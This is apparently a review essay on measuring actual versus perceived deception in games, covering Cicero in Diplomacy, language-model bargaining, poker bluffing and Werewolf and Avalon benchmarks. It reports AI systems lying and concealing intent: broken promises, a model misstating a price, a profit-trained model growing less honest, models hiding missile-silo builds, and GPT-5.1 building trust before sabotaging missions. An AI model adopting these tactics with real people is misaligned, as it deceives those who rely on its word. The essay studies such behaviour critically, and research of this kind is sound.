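Meta's Cicero, released in 2022, combined a program that planned moves with a language model that wrote messages to fit the plan. Cicero is old for an AI system, so results about it shouldn't be read as results about current models. But the 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran still allow an unusually direct comparison of how people judge human and AI negotiators in the same game.

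Two to four people played in each game, and Cicero played the remaining countries. Games usually lasted fourteen ten-minute turns, and people earned at least $70 for about three hours' play. They knew a computer was playing but not which countries it controlled, and they guessed which opponents were human as the game went on. The F1 score of their guesses rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games.

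| Sender and receiver | Messages | Suspected as lies | Broken promises flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 1,005 (14.4%) | 53 (0.76%) |
| Person to a person | 2,276 | 162 (7.1%) | 35 (1.5%) |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | no label | 63 (1.2%) |

People suspected Cicero's messages twice as often as they suspected each other's, but Cicero broke its promises to them about half as often. In a survey after the games, 45% of the 42 responses agreed that human players had communicated transparently, and 17% agreed that the AI players had.

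The promise figures are much less reliable than the suspicion figures. A program found the broken promises by comparing messages with moves, and experts checked its results on a sample of 4,792 messages. It flagged 39 messages, of which 20 contained real broken promises (a precision of 0.51), and missed another 8 (a recall of 0.71). Correcting the table's counts for these errors gives about 38 broken promises by Cicero (0.5% of messages) and 25 by people to each other (1.1%). Both rates are lower than those in the table, but people still break promises about twice as often as Cicero.

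That correction is valid only if the program is equally accurate on Cicero's messages and people's. Wongkamjan and colleagues checked a mixture of the two and give only one precision, so the accuracy could differ. If all 53 of Cicero's flagged promises were broken and only half of the 35 human ones were, the rates would be almost identical, at 0.76% and 0.77%. The extra suspicion would be justified only if Cicero were a good deal worse than people, which would also require the program to miss a much larger share of Cicero's broken promises. Cicero was probably no worse than people at keeping its word about moves, but it is doubtful whether it was twice as good.

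Cicero could also have told lies that the program can't detect, such as false claims about its alliances or about what another country had said. But frequent lying would not easily explain how often people suspected it. When people wrote to each other, receivers suspected 5 of 45 lies (11%) and 157 of 2,231 other messages (7%). At those rates, they would have suspected about 11% of Cicero's messages even if every one had been a lie, but they suspected 14.4%. The 11% is based on only 45 lies, so it could easily be off by several percentage points, and Cicero's lies may have been clumsier than people's. Still, the more natural explanation is that people needed less evidence to call Cicero's messages lies (a lower response threshold).

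Players' suspicion therefore seems to have depended more on whether they thought the sender was a person or a machine than on what the sender did. The evidence is indirect, because the 14.4% and 7.1% figures group messages by what the sender really was, and some players guessed wrong. A better test would compare how often receivers suspected Cicero's messages when they thought it was a person and when they thought it was a machine. Wongkamjan and colleagues collected the guesses and suspicions needed for this comparison.

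People also had reasons to distrust Cicero that had nothing to do with its being a machine. It was usually winning, and sensible Diplomacy players distrust the strongest country on the board. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe its messages as transactional, with little of the alliance-building that good human players do well. A human who won as often and wrote the same way might have attracted similar suspicion. To tell whether people distrusted Cicero because it was an AI or because of how it played and wrote, researchers would need games in which people received the same messages from a supposed human and a supposed AI.

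The suspicion may have made Cicero less persuasive. People followed a suggestion they had not already planned to follow 21.1% of the time when it came from another person, and 10.9% of the time when it came from Cicero. Distrust could explain this, but so could poorer suggestions. The people still lost, and Cicero didn't need to persuade them in order to win. When Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play each other, a copy that could send messages about moves did better than one sending random messages by an estimated 0.2 supply centres, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 centres.

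People were also less honest with Cicero than with each other. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, and 45 of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent. As a share of the messages sent to each kind of receiver, the rates are 5.3% for Cicero and 2.0% for people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to Cicero more because they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge. Some may also have felt less guilty about lying to a machine.

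### When people wrote to each other

The 2,276 messages between people have both labels, so they can be compared with the two test games from 2020. The 2020 figures for suspicions and false alarms are calculated from the F1 score, as above.

| | Peskov and colleagues, test games | Wongkamjan and colleagues, people to people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 2,475 | 2,276 |
| Lies | 207 (8.4%) | 45 (2.0%) |
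| Messages suspected | about 166 (6.7%) | 162 (7.1%) |
| Lies caught | 42 | 5 |
| Hit rate | 20% | 11% |
| False-alarm rate | about 5.5% | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues report the five lies caught as 0.2%, which is their share of all 2,276 messages. The five are 11% of the 45 lies told. Suspecting 162 messages at random would catch about three lies, so catching five is hardly evidence of skill. The players in 2020 did better, catching 42 lies when random suspicion would have caught about 14.

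Several differences between the studies could account for this. Players in 2020 often had days to think about a message and compare it with what others had said, while the later players had ten minutes to deal with up to six opponents. The later players also knew that a computer was in the game, which may have made them more suspicious of everyone. Senders in the later study could also mark evasive messages as "neutral". If receivers suspected those messages, the study would count reasonable suspicions as false alarms.

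The sender labels in the Cicero games are also open to some doubt. Experts read 1,611 human messages and judged 16 to be deceptive. The senders had marked 75 as lies, and only three messages were in both sets. One reason is that people change their minds. In one case, France agreed to keep troops out of Burgundy, marked the message as true, and then moved into Burgundy. Another reason is that experts can't detect every false expression of friendship. Neither set is simply wrong, but a receiver who predicts betrayal well could score poorly against the senders' labels.

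Other evidence is more favorable to self-reports. In *Unraveling the Tapestry of Deception and Personality*, Jahan and Mell (2024) had people bargain with a computer agent that had an on-screen face. The software recorded whether people misstated their preferences or invented an alternative offer, and their own accounts of how truthful they had been agreed significantly with the record. But those lies are clear-cut, and a person can know whether they generally lied without being able to classify every hint and half-promise in a Diplomacy game. The comparison also covers only the person's own honesty and has no receiver label.

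### Language models at the table

Newer language models can play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had four models play France in eight games each and checked whether they kept their promises. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out the promises, and another compared them with France's next orders. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, 35%, and Kimi K2 broke the largest, 51%.

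These figures can't be compared directly with Cicero's 0.76%, because they are shares of promises and Cicero's is a share of all messages, most of which promise nothing. They also include some promises broken through incompetence. The models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another country's units and only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues take this as a sign that models understand which promises would limit them most. But they also found that models without special training often got support orders wrong, and that the game rejected between 6% and 14% of all orders in their main tests. A model can promise support sincerely and then write an order that the game won't accept. Staying neutral usually requires no order, so that promise is easier to keep.

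Duffy and colleagues also tested whether lies worked. They set up a position in which every other country regarded Turkey as an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win the others over by a particular method, such as reason, a sincere apology or lying. One small model, Mistral Small, played all the other countries and rated each one's relationship with Turkey after the negotiations. Lying moved a country away from "enemy" 11% of the time, and lying and apologies both worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy.

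A relationship rating comes from the receiver, so it is a step towards a receiver label, but it follows a whole round of negotiation and doesn't show which statements the receiver believed. Mistral Small could have recognised Turkey's lie and still decided that it needed Turkey's help, or it could have believed everything Turkey said and remained an enemy.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) comes closest to providing paired labels for AI negotiators. In its experiments, models haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each side had a reservation price, the worst price at which it would still trade. The buyer's was always higher than the seller's, so a deal could always benefit both. In some games, one side knew both prices and the other knew only the range in which its opponent's price lay. In one example, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a reservation price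 of $1.29 offered its goods for $1.95, calling this a "fair price".

A third model, GPT-5.2, was given each conversation and both true prices, and it scored two things from 0 to 4. The first was the informed side's honesty about its own price, where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true, and 4 meant helpful even against its own interest. The second was the uninformed side's credulity, where 0 meant ignoring the opponent's claims and 4 meant trusting them completely. When only one side knew both prices, the five models tested averaged 1.0 to 1.3 for honesty and 2.3 to 2.7 for credulity.

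Speakers were mostly misleading and listeners mildly trusting, but these results don't directly measure a gap between actual and perceived deception, because the listeners never said what they believed. The judge inferred their beliefs from their replies. Because it had the true prices, it may have rated listeners as more gullible when they accepted claims it could identify as false. Each score also covers a whole negotiation, so a buyer who doubted three claims and believed one gets a single number. Miceli-Barone and colleagues repeated the scoring with a second model, GLM 5.2, which ranked the experiments in nearly the same order for honesty but drew the line between lying and misleading in a different place. The second judge also had the true prices, so its agreement with the first doesn't show what the listeners believed.

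The prices usually favored the uninformed side, which was supposedly the credulous one, so whatever it believed cost it little. For example, uninformed buyers facing Claude Sonnet 4.6 sellers took 70% of the available gain. Because the uninformed side didn't know its opponent's limit, it tended to open with an extreme offer, which was beyond that limit in about two thirds of games. The informed side then made concessions.

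That changed when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with rewards based only on its own profit. When they trained it as a seller, its honesty score fell by as much as 0.72, and in one version the average price rose above the buyer's reservation price, so buyers lost money on average. Yet the trained sellers relied mainly on aggressive offers. When the researchers removed the messages and left only the numerical offers, the sellers still pushed up the price, although far fewer deals went through. A seller can therefore become less honest and more harmful even if its lies don't cause most of the harm.

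Accepting a bad deal doesn't prove that a player believed a lie. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 tried 13 times to accept an offer that would have left it worse off, even though it knew what the goods were worth to it or had cost it. A safeguard blocked each attempt. A researcher who inferred belief from acceptance could count some of these poor decisions as successful deceptions.

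Other recent work measures the sender more closely than the receiver. *Age of LLM* (2026) compares models' messages in a two-player war game with the actions they took in the same half-turn. Models announced building a missile silo much less often than other routine actions. They concealed it with talk about the economy, though nobody had told them to. They announced 48% of launches. In *PieArena* (2026), one judge model counts claims that contradict the facts of a negotiation, and another rates each negotiator's integrity and reliability from 0 to 100. Neither measures whether the other party believed a particular claim.

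*Should I Trust You?* reuses Peskov and colleagues' sender labels to build a lie detector but adds no new judgements by receivers. Neither the Diplomacy games between language models nor these bargaining studies have paired labels, because the receivers did not judge each message. Adding those judgements would take little effort, since a model can answer a question after every message without fatigue, though the wording of the question would affect its answers.

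The newest paired records of perceived and actual deception in bargaining come from people. *Buyer–Seller-Deception-Game Dataset* (Dinges, Fiedler and colleagues, 2026) describes 500 videos of online exchanges between a buyer and a seller. The seller knew the colour of a card that stood for a product's quality and could earn money by misleading the buyer, who earned money by detecting deception. Because the card's colour is known and each seller faced several buyers, researchers can check whether a lie fooled everyone or only one trusting person. In a further round, buyers could ask an AI lie detector for help after hearing the seller's recommendation, or in some sessions learn the card's true colour from the experimenter.

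## Poker: what cards and calls show about bluffing

In poker, as in the buyer and seller's game, a card establishes what the sender knew. It is much harder to tell what the opponent believed, because a call or a fold can follow from many different beliefs about the bet.

### Which bets count as bluffs

Even when researchers know the cards, they have to decide how weak a hand must be for a bet on it to count as a bluff. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) defines a bluff as a bet on a hand that is unlikely to be best if the opponent calls. It also lists the semi-bluff, a bet on a weak hand that later cards could make strong. A semi-bluffer hopes for a fold but has a reasonable chance of winning after a call, so the bet is only partly a pretence.

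In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) had seven language models play Texas hold'em, in which each player combines two private cards with up to five shared ones. Once the first three shared cards have appeared, any bet or raise counts as a bluff attempt if the player's equity (the estimated chance of winning if the hand is played to the end) is below 35%. A common semi-bluff, betting with four hearts at that point, falls almost exactly on that line because the player will complete a flush about 35% of the time. Small differences in the player's other ways of winning can therefore decide whether the bet is labelled a bluff. The cut-off also stays the same however many opponents remain. With four players left in a hand, the average chance of winning is 25%, so a player who bets with a 30% chance is labelled as bluffing despite having a better chance than average.

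A player's cards also reveal little about why the player made a bet. Besides trying to win the pot, a player may bluff to keep the opponent uncertain. *Bayesian Poker* (2013) traces this second purpose to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Even a failed bluff can serve it, since an opponent who has caught one is more likely to call when the player later bets a strong hand. The program in *Bayesian Poker* also randomises its choices when two actions look about equally good, and some of its apparent bluffs result only from this randomisation.

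### What a call shows

Suppose that the betting is in its last round and that the opponent has a middling hand, which beats every bluff and loses to every strong hand. The pot is P, the bettor adds B, and the opponent thinks the chance of a bluff is q. Calling costs B. It wins P + B if the bet is a bluff and loses B if it isn't, so the average gain is

q(P + B) − (1 − q)B.

Folding neither wins nor loses any more money, so calling is worthwhile when q is greater than B/(P + 2B). This threshold is 1/3 for a bet the size of the pot, 1/4 for half the pot and 2/5 for twice the pot. It stays below 1/2 for a bet of any size.

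A player who thinks a pot-sized bet is 60% likely to be honest should still call it. A researcher would be wrong to label that call "believed it was a bluff". Folds are just as ambiguous. Someone who always puts the chance of a bluff at 30% should call a half-pot bet and fold to a pot-sized one. They would appear to have changed their mind, even though only the size of the bet had changed.

Poker players know this threshold as the "pot odds", and Singla and colleagues include it in the instructions for each decision. But even a player who follows it exactly may call for reasons unrelated to bluffing. In one hand from the study, Claude Opus 4.6 held two aces with a ten, a four and a two on the table, and bet $130 into a pot of $250. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed about a 25% chance of winning to call. Two of the shared cards were hearts, and Claude noted in its reasoning that Gemini might be hoping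 for a flush. If Gemini held two hearts, it could sensibly have called even if it was certain that Claude had a strong hand.

The caller's own cards matter too, as Kuhn poker, a miniature game, shows. In the version in *EpiAgent* (2026), two players each put in one chip and receive one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king, and a bet is one chip. A player with the king should call any bet and a player with the jack should fold, whatever they think of the bettor. Only a player with the queen has to consider whether the opponent is bluffing, and should call if the chance of a bluff is above 1/4.

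Even that isn't quite right for these games, because the player with the most chips after five rounds wins. A player who is slightly behind in the last round loses the match by folding, so they should call with the queen however unlikely a bluff seems. Tournament players can face similar pressures. *EpiAgent* does prompt its players to form beliefs about their opponent's general type and next move, but a player can believe that an opponent bluffs a lot without judging whether a particular bet is a bluff.

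### A bluff that the opponent cannot pick out

Ganzfried (2022), in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, analyses a game simple enough to work out exactly what a perfectly informed opponent should believe. Two players each put in 50 cents, making a pot of $1. One player, the bettor, is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand, and knows which. The bettor can bet or check (decline to bet), and the opponent can call a bet or fold. Suppose the bettor has $1 left, enough for a pot-sized bet.

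The bettor should always bet the winning hand. If bluffs made up less than a third of the bets, the opponent should always fold, so the bettor could profit by bluffing more. If they made up more than a third, the opponent should always call, and bluffing would lose money. The strategies are stable only when one bet in three is a bluff, so the bettor bluffs with half of the losing hands.

A similar argument fixes how often the opponent calls. A bluff wins the $1 pot if the opponent folds and loses $1 if the opponent calls. If the opponent called less than half the time, the bettor would bluff with every losing hand, and if the opponent called more often, the bettor would never bluff. So the opponent calls exactly half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. Over 400 hands, the average results for the 300 bets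 would be:

| | Opponent called | Opponent folded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong hand** | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| **Bluff** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| **Total** | 150 | 150 | 300 |

The opponent thinks each bet has a one-in-three chance of being a bluff, and one in three bets is a bluff, so there is no gap between perceived and actual deception. Yet the opponent calls bluffs and strong hands equally often, so discrimination (d′) is zero. The bettor bets the same amount with bluffs and strong hands, so an opponent who sees only the bet cannot detect these bluffs in the strict sense, even with perfect knowledge of the bettor's strategy.

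The opponent still loses money despite being right on average. Ganzfried's payoff formula gives the bettor an average gain of 25 cents a hand. If the bettor never bluffed, the opponent could fold to every bet and break even.

A researcher who had only the calls would see something quite different. Treating each call as a suspicion gives a rate gap of about +17 percentage points, since the opponent called 50% of the bets and only 33% were bluffs. The apparent gap also changes with the amount the bettor has available to bet:

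| Size of bet | Bets that are bluffs | Bets called | Apparent rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 25% | 67% | +42 points |
| The pot | 33% | 50% | +17 points |
| Twice the pot | 40% | 33% | −7 points |

The opponent's belief is exactly right in every row. The opponents in the first and last rows differ only in the size of the bets they face, though someone comparing them might conclude that one was paranoid and the other gullible. Individual calls aren't evidence of belief here either, because the opponent has the same belief before calling as before folding.

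Outside this model, even the correct calling rate is hard to know. The usual guideline is to call with probability pot/(pot + bet), which is 50% for a pot-sized bet. *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (2019) compares this guideline with the equilibrium calling rate in 100,000 random games with pot-sized bets. The equilibrium rate tended to fall as the bettor's hands got stronger relative to the caller's, and was above 50% in many games. A player who calls 40% of pot-sized bets may therefore be playing correctly against someone who usually has good cards.

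### People at the table

In live poker, the way a player's arm moves when pushing chips forward may reveal a bluff that the bet or the player's face does not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Calling a Bluff* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Michael Slepian showed volunteers 20 clips, each under two seconds long, of players in the 2009 World Series of Poker. Volunteers who saw only the players' faces judged the quality of their hands worse than chance, while those who saw only their arms judged it accurately, perhaps because confident players move more smoothly. The experiment did not record what the players' real opponents thought.

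*Poker Bluff Detection Dataset Based on Facial Analysis* (Feinland, Barkovitch and Lee, 2022) also uses data from professional tournaments. A poster on the same project by Ciftci, Feinland and colleagues (2021) describes four videos, 48 minutes in total, with more than 31,000 frames showing the faces of 25 players. The researchers labelled bluffs by hand from the cards and bets, then trained a neural network to recognise bluffing from the face. They describe its accuracy as high for a first attempt.

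This dataset has a good sender label, and the players had large sums at stake, which is rare in research on lying. But neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so the 31,000 frames contain far fewer than 31,000 independent examples of bluffing or not bluffing. The dataset also has no receiver label, so the network's success would show that faces contain some information about bluffs, but not whether anyone at the table noticed it. That success also seems to conflict with Slepian's result, although a network trained on thousands of labelled frames could well find signs that untrained viewers misread.

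Other experiments make the decision to call or fold easier to interpret. In *Human Wagering Behavior Depends on Opponents' Faces*, participants saw a different opponent's face in each hand, and the faces affected whether they called or folded, even though the opponents bet at random. Participants had always put in 100 chips and faced a bet of 5,000, so they needed to win about 49% of the time for a call to break even. Because these amounts never changed, a difference in calls with the same cards is fairly good evidence of a difference in belief. However, a friendly or threatening face could also have changed how willing participants were to gamble, and because the opponents bet at random, there was no bluffing strategy to detect.

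In *Distributed Neural Activity Patterns during Human-to-Human Competition*, two people face each other in a game very like Ganzfried's. One player sees a high or low card and bets or folds. The other has no card and must decide whether to match the bet, so they only have to work out what the first player holds. A results screen then reveals the card, which provides a sender label for each bet. The receiver's response depends on little except their judgement of the bettor, but because it is a wager, a receiver who thinks a bluff fairly unlikely may still find it worth matching the bet.

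Studies of who bluffs usually leave out the opponent being bluffed. *To Bluff like a Man or Fold like a Girl?* gave participants four simulated online hands and recorded whether they bluffed. Palomaki (2016), in *Machiavelli as a poker mate*, used similar tasks with 490 people and found that more Machiavellian players made larger bluffs but did not bluff more often. An opponent needs to be more suspicious to call a larger bluff. Palomaki asked how much players minded falling for a strong hand played weakly, but that question measures a general sensitivity, not whether they suspected a trap in any particular hand.

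### Programs and language models

Computer players make it easy to collect large numbers of bluffs. In *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025) trained two programs, DQN and CFR, against each other, then recorded 100,000 more games between them. Leduc Hold'em is a small poker game in which each player has one private card and one shared card appears halfway through. DQN learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. CFR repeatedly adjusts its strategy towards actions that would have done better, which under the right conditions brings it close to an equilibrium.

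In their simpler test, Začiragić and colleagues count a raise as a bluff if the player's card is lower than a ten and doesn't make a pair. Some of these "bluffs" probably came from the player with the better hand, since before the shared card appears, a nine beats at least 28 of the 51 cards the opponent could hold. They count a bluff as successful if the opponent folds immediately, even with a worse card. By this test, 36% of CFR's bluffs and 34% of DQN's succeeded.

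The formal definition used by Začiragić and colleagues comes closer to perceived deception. It requires the player's hand to be weaker than the observer would expect after seeing the raise, and the raise to pay better than a passive move. Computing the observer's full belief would have taken too long, so they used the average strength of the hands with which players had made the same move. This average approximates what a well-informed observer would expect, which may differ from what the opponent had learned to expect. The success rates under this test were 37% for CFR and 39% for DQN.

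Začiragić and colleagues suggest that the success rates are similar because the two programs respond to deception about equally well. A simpler explanation is that both faced the same fixed bet sizes. In Ganzfried's game, the share of bluffs that succeed depends only on the size of the bet relative to the pot, and the opponent can't tell a bluff from a strong hand. Two programs could therefore fold to bluffs at the same rate without either recognising them.

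Language models write down their reasons, and these could supply both labels. In *Poker Arena*, Singla and colleagues have GPT-5.4 mini read what the bettor wrote and decide whether the bettor knew its hand was weak. This separates deliberate bluffs from blunders, but a player who knows its hand is weak may bet hoping to improve it, with little thought of misleading anyone. They also say they chose a judge from outside the contestants' model families, yet GPT-5.4 was one of the contestants.

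The bluffing scores are based on very few bluffs. Grok 4 came first with 0.83 out of 1, but it attempted only six bluffs in 1,000 hands, four of which made every remaining opponent fold. By the study's own standard, full confidence in a score requires at least 20 attempts. A panel of models also scored how well each player's reasoning described its opponents. To get the top mark, a player had to name an opponent, identify a habit it had observed and adapt its strategy to that habit. It did not have to say whether it thought the current bet was a bluff, so the receiver label is missing, although someone could look for such judgements in the saved reasoning. The same might be possible with the AgentTexasPoker logs on Hugging Face, which include transcripts and a record of each hand but no labels for bluffs or beliefs.

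*Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) provides the nearest thing to recorded beliefs. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played 100 hands per session, and in half of the 20 sessions they could keep notes on one another. One note reads, "Doyle is a calling station—never call his river bets with one pair". (A calling station is a player who calls too often, and the river is the last shared card.) In effect, the writer believed that Doyle's river bets were seldom bluffs.

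Lin and Hou distinguish simple bluffs from bluffs made because the player expects a particular opponent to fold. One player noted that Doyle folded to aggression, then raised three times with a nine and a six until an opponent gave up. Players with notes made these targeted bluffs in 18.2% of hands if they had also received strategy advice, and in 11.6% if they hadn't. Players without notes made none. This difference may be partly an artefact, because evidence of a player's belief about an opponent is much easier to find when the player has written it down.

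Of the notes' 56 descriptions of opponents, 55.4% were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from the table average, which is indistinguishable from guessing. More emphatic descriptions did tend to concern players who differed more from the average, so the notes contained some information. All three players were copies of one model, however, and there may have been few real differences to find. A more basic problem with using the notes as a receiver label is that they describe habits, and a player who writes that Doyle rarely bluffs may still suspect a particular bet. Lin and Hou could have obtained the missing label by asking each player, before it called or folded, how likely it thought a bluff was.

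Some poker programs already calculate a figure close to the perceived chance of a bluff. Patrick, the program in *Playing the Player* (2025), narrows down the hands an opponent could have after each action and works out a "Chance I'm Beat" before it acts. When Patrick holds a hand that beats only bluffs, one minus this figure is its estimated chance that the opponent is bluffing. Saving that estimate with the opponent's cards would provide labels for both perceived and actual bluffing on every bet.

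A network may contain a numerical estimate of the hidden cards even if it doesn't report one. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) trains a language-model-style network on records of poker hands and uses simple classifiers to look for this estimate in the network's internal activity. A classifier can find information that the network never uses, so the research design also includes altering the estimate and checking whether the network's choice of action changes as expected.

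### Asking for a verdict

Some other card games require players to judge whether an opponent is lying. In the usual rules of Bluff, an opponent can challenge each claim about the face-down cards or let it pass. A liar who is caught picks up the pile, as does a challenger who is wrong. Because the two penalties are about equal, a challenge makes sense when a lie seems more likely than not. A challenge is therefore much better evidence of what the challenger believes than a call in poker is of what the caller believes.

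Merrill and Srivastava labelled the speaker's claims in their Bluff games, but not what the other player believed. They also kept equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples, so their data cannot show how often the models would normally lie.

*Biases in Bluffing* (Holm, 2004) recorded both actual and perceived deception in a face-to-face game. The sender learned which of two equally likely states was true and made a statement about it. The receiver won money for correctly guessing whether the statement was true. Because correct guesses of "true" and "false" paid the same, each guess shows which answer the receiver thought more likely. Senders told the truth more often than standard game theory predicts.

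Holm's theory also gives a reason to be careful with the base rate of lies, because better lie detection can lead to more lying. Suppose that receivers recognise half of all lies with certainty and get no clue about any other statement. If senders lied half the time, most statements without a clue would be true, so receivers should believe them all, and senders would gain by lying more. The two sides balance only when senders lie two thirds of the time, because unrecognised lies are then as common as truths.

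No published poker study appears to have asked opponents, hand by hand, whether they thought they were being bluffed. Players could probably answer that question. In *Probability estimation in poker*, Liley and Rakow (2010) asked 69 moderately experienced players, early in a hand, to estimate their chance of ending up with the best cards. For more than five sixths of them, the estimates correlated above 0.8 with the true probabilities, although players paid too little attention to the number of opponents. Judging whether a person is bluffing may be much harder than estimating the strength of cards. A study could ask players how likely it is that they are being bluffed, after each bet and before they call or fold, pay them for accuracy, and record everyone's cards, including those of players who win without showing them.

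## Social deduction: Werewolf, Mafia and related games

*WOLF*, a Werewolf benchmark for AI players by Agarwal and colleagues, includes the receiver labels missing from the poker studies, along with the speakers' assessments of their own statements. Each game had four ordinary villagers, two werewolves, a seer and a doctor. The werewolves won 70% of the games, the villagers won 10%, and the rest ended without a winner.

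### What the listeners in *WOLF* caught

The main results count judgements, so a statement that five players assessed appears five times.

| | Listener accepted it | Listener flagged it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speaker called it truthful** | 270 | 213 | 483 |
| **Speaker called it deceptive** | 526 | 702 | 1,228 |
| **Total** | 796 | 915 | 1,711 |

Listeners flagged 57% of deceptive statements and 44% of truthful ones as deceptive. Overall, they flagged 53% of statements, while speakers had marked 72% as deceptive, a rate gap of −18 percentage points.

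Agarwal and colleagues describe the listeners as cautious because most of their suspicions were correct (77% by these counts). But 72% of the judgements concerned deceptive statements, so a listener who flagged statements at random would have been right 72% of the time. The listeners also doubted 44% of truthful statements, which isn't very cautious.

Other figures in the paper are inconsistent with these counts and with each other. The abstract gives 7,320 statements from 100 games. The results section gives an average of 32.4 statements per game, which would make 3,240 over 100 games, but a total of 324, which would fit ten games. The table above can't come from those 324 statements. It includes 387 judgements by doctors, but each game has only one doctor and players in other roles made 285 of the statements, so there could be at most 285 such judgements.

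The deception rates vary just as much. The abstract gives 31% for werewolves, the results section gives 69% for speakers of all roles, and a breakdown by type of deception implies 40%. Agarwal and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of 52% and a hit rate of 48%, but the counts give 57% for both. The reported figures can't be right, because they are lower than the paper's figures for all four roles, and an overall rate can't be lower than the lowest rate among the groups it combines.

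Agarwal and colleagues' account of which lies succeed contradicts their own data. They write that omissions often go unnoticed, while listeners flag fabrications more reliably. In their breakdown, listeners flagged 57.5% of omissions and only 40.1% of fabrications. Listeners also flagged 51.4% of truthful statements, slightly more than the average of about 48% across all four types of deception.

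The method is still usable despite these problems, because it produces both labels for every statement. Agarwal and colleagues have released their logs, so somebody could recount the labels. There is also still weak evidence that listeners could barely tell lies from truths. The hit rate was 13 points above the false-alarm rate in the main table and about 4 points below it in the breakdown by type. The listeners' suspicion scores support a similar conclusion, since a randomly chosen lie would score higher than a randomly chosen truth about 55% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The paper gives no reliable figure for how often the models lied and no reliable ranking of which lies worked best.

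Players with honest roles also seem to have attracted as much suspicion as werewolves. Listeners flagged about 60% of statements by werewolves and by doctors, and 62% of those by seers. Seers often hold back results until there is enough evidence, which can look evasive. Average suspicion of them fell from 57% to 49% once they revealed what they knew. Agarwal and colleagues report that suspicion of werewolves rose from 52% to 62% over the course of a game, while suspicion of doctors stayed near 45%. But in their breakdown by role, average suspicion of doctors is 61%, which conflicts with the 45% figure, so it is doubtful that listeners learned whom to distrust.

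### How an accusation changes a listener's mind

A listener can doubt a statement and still be influenced by it. Wongkamjan and colleagues had said that measuring deception properly in Diplomacy would require the receiver's beliefs before and after a message. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected such beliefs for Werewolf in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*

Language models played 200 seven-player games, and Yang and colleagues used another model to find 1,224 messages in which one player voiced suspicion of another or accused them. They showed each game to 40 configurations of open-weight models (which anyone can download) from the viewpoint of a surviving village-side player. Before reading the message, each configuration rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly village-side) to +3 (strongly wolf-side). After reading it, the configuration reported how far its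 view of each player had moved, again from −3 to +3. In a smaller follow-up, Yang and colleagues tested six closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The table shows the average change in suspicion of the accused.

| Earlier view of the accuser | Open models, villager accuses | Open models, wolf accuses | Closed models, villager accuses | Closed models, wolf accuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
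| Trusted | +0.94 | +0.96 | +0.63 | +0.81 |
| Neutral | +0.71 | +0.53 | +0.35 | +0.05 |
| Distrusted | +0.33 | +0.14 | −0.46 | −0.62 |

When the open models trusted the accuser, a wolf's accusation raised suspicion of the target as much as a villager's did. Yang and colleagues also separated true accusations from false ones, which are lies when they come from wolves but usually honest mistakes when they come from villagers. False accusations from trusted wolves raised suspicion by 0.97, and those from trusted villagers raised it by 0.96. The models evidently could not tell lies from mistakes by reading the messages.

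Yang and colleagues conclude that models accept a trusted player's accusation without considering that the player may be mistaken or deceptive. That seems a little harsh. A player with good reason to think someone is a villager should take that person's accusation seriously, and a shift of about one point on a scale that goes up to three isn't blind acceptance. The model made a more serious mistake earlier, when it decided that a wolf was a villager.

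Larger models were better at resisting wolves they already distrusted. After such a wolf accused someone, models with up to 4 billion parameters still became 0.30 points more suspicious of the accused. Models with at least 30 billion became 0.12 points less suspicious of the accused and more suspicious of the wolf. The closed models resisted more strongly, but they still followed wolves they trusted. Their resistance could also hurt honest players, because an accusation from a villager they distrusted made them less suspicious of the accused.

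These figures have some weaknesses as receiver labels. The models were reading a log and had no stake in the game. They also saw their own earlier rating and had to estimate how much it had changed, which may have anchored their answers. Yang and colleagues chose this method because a model asked for a new rating might reassess the whole game, which would hide the effect of one message.

Accusations work best when they come from a trusted player, so a deceiver has good reason to build trust first. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, looked for this tactic in Avalon, where a secret evil minority tries to make the group's missions fail. An evil player sent on a mission can let it succeed and sabotage a later one. Copies of GPT-5.1 let early missions succeed in 9 of 12 games when set to reason at medium or high effort, and in 27 of 76 other games at low effort, though twelve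 games is a small sample. The tactic makes statements harder to label, because a player who cites a successful mission as evidence of loyalty is describing something that really happened.

Ellawela also let the players remember earlier games. Over 30 games, the two players whom others had described most favourably took part in 46% more missions than the two described least favourably. Players wrote these descriptions after learning everyone's role, so they are poor evidence of what anyone believed during play. Players called one of the group, Bob, "straightforward" 27 times after he had played on the good side and never after he had played on the evil side. They may just have described the same conduct differently once they knew its purpose.

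### Detection by a later reader

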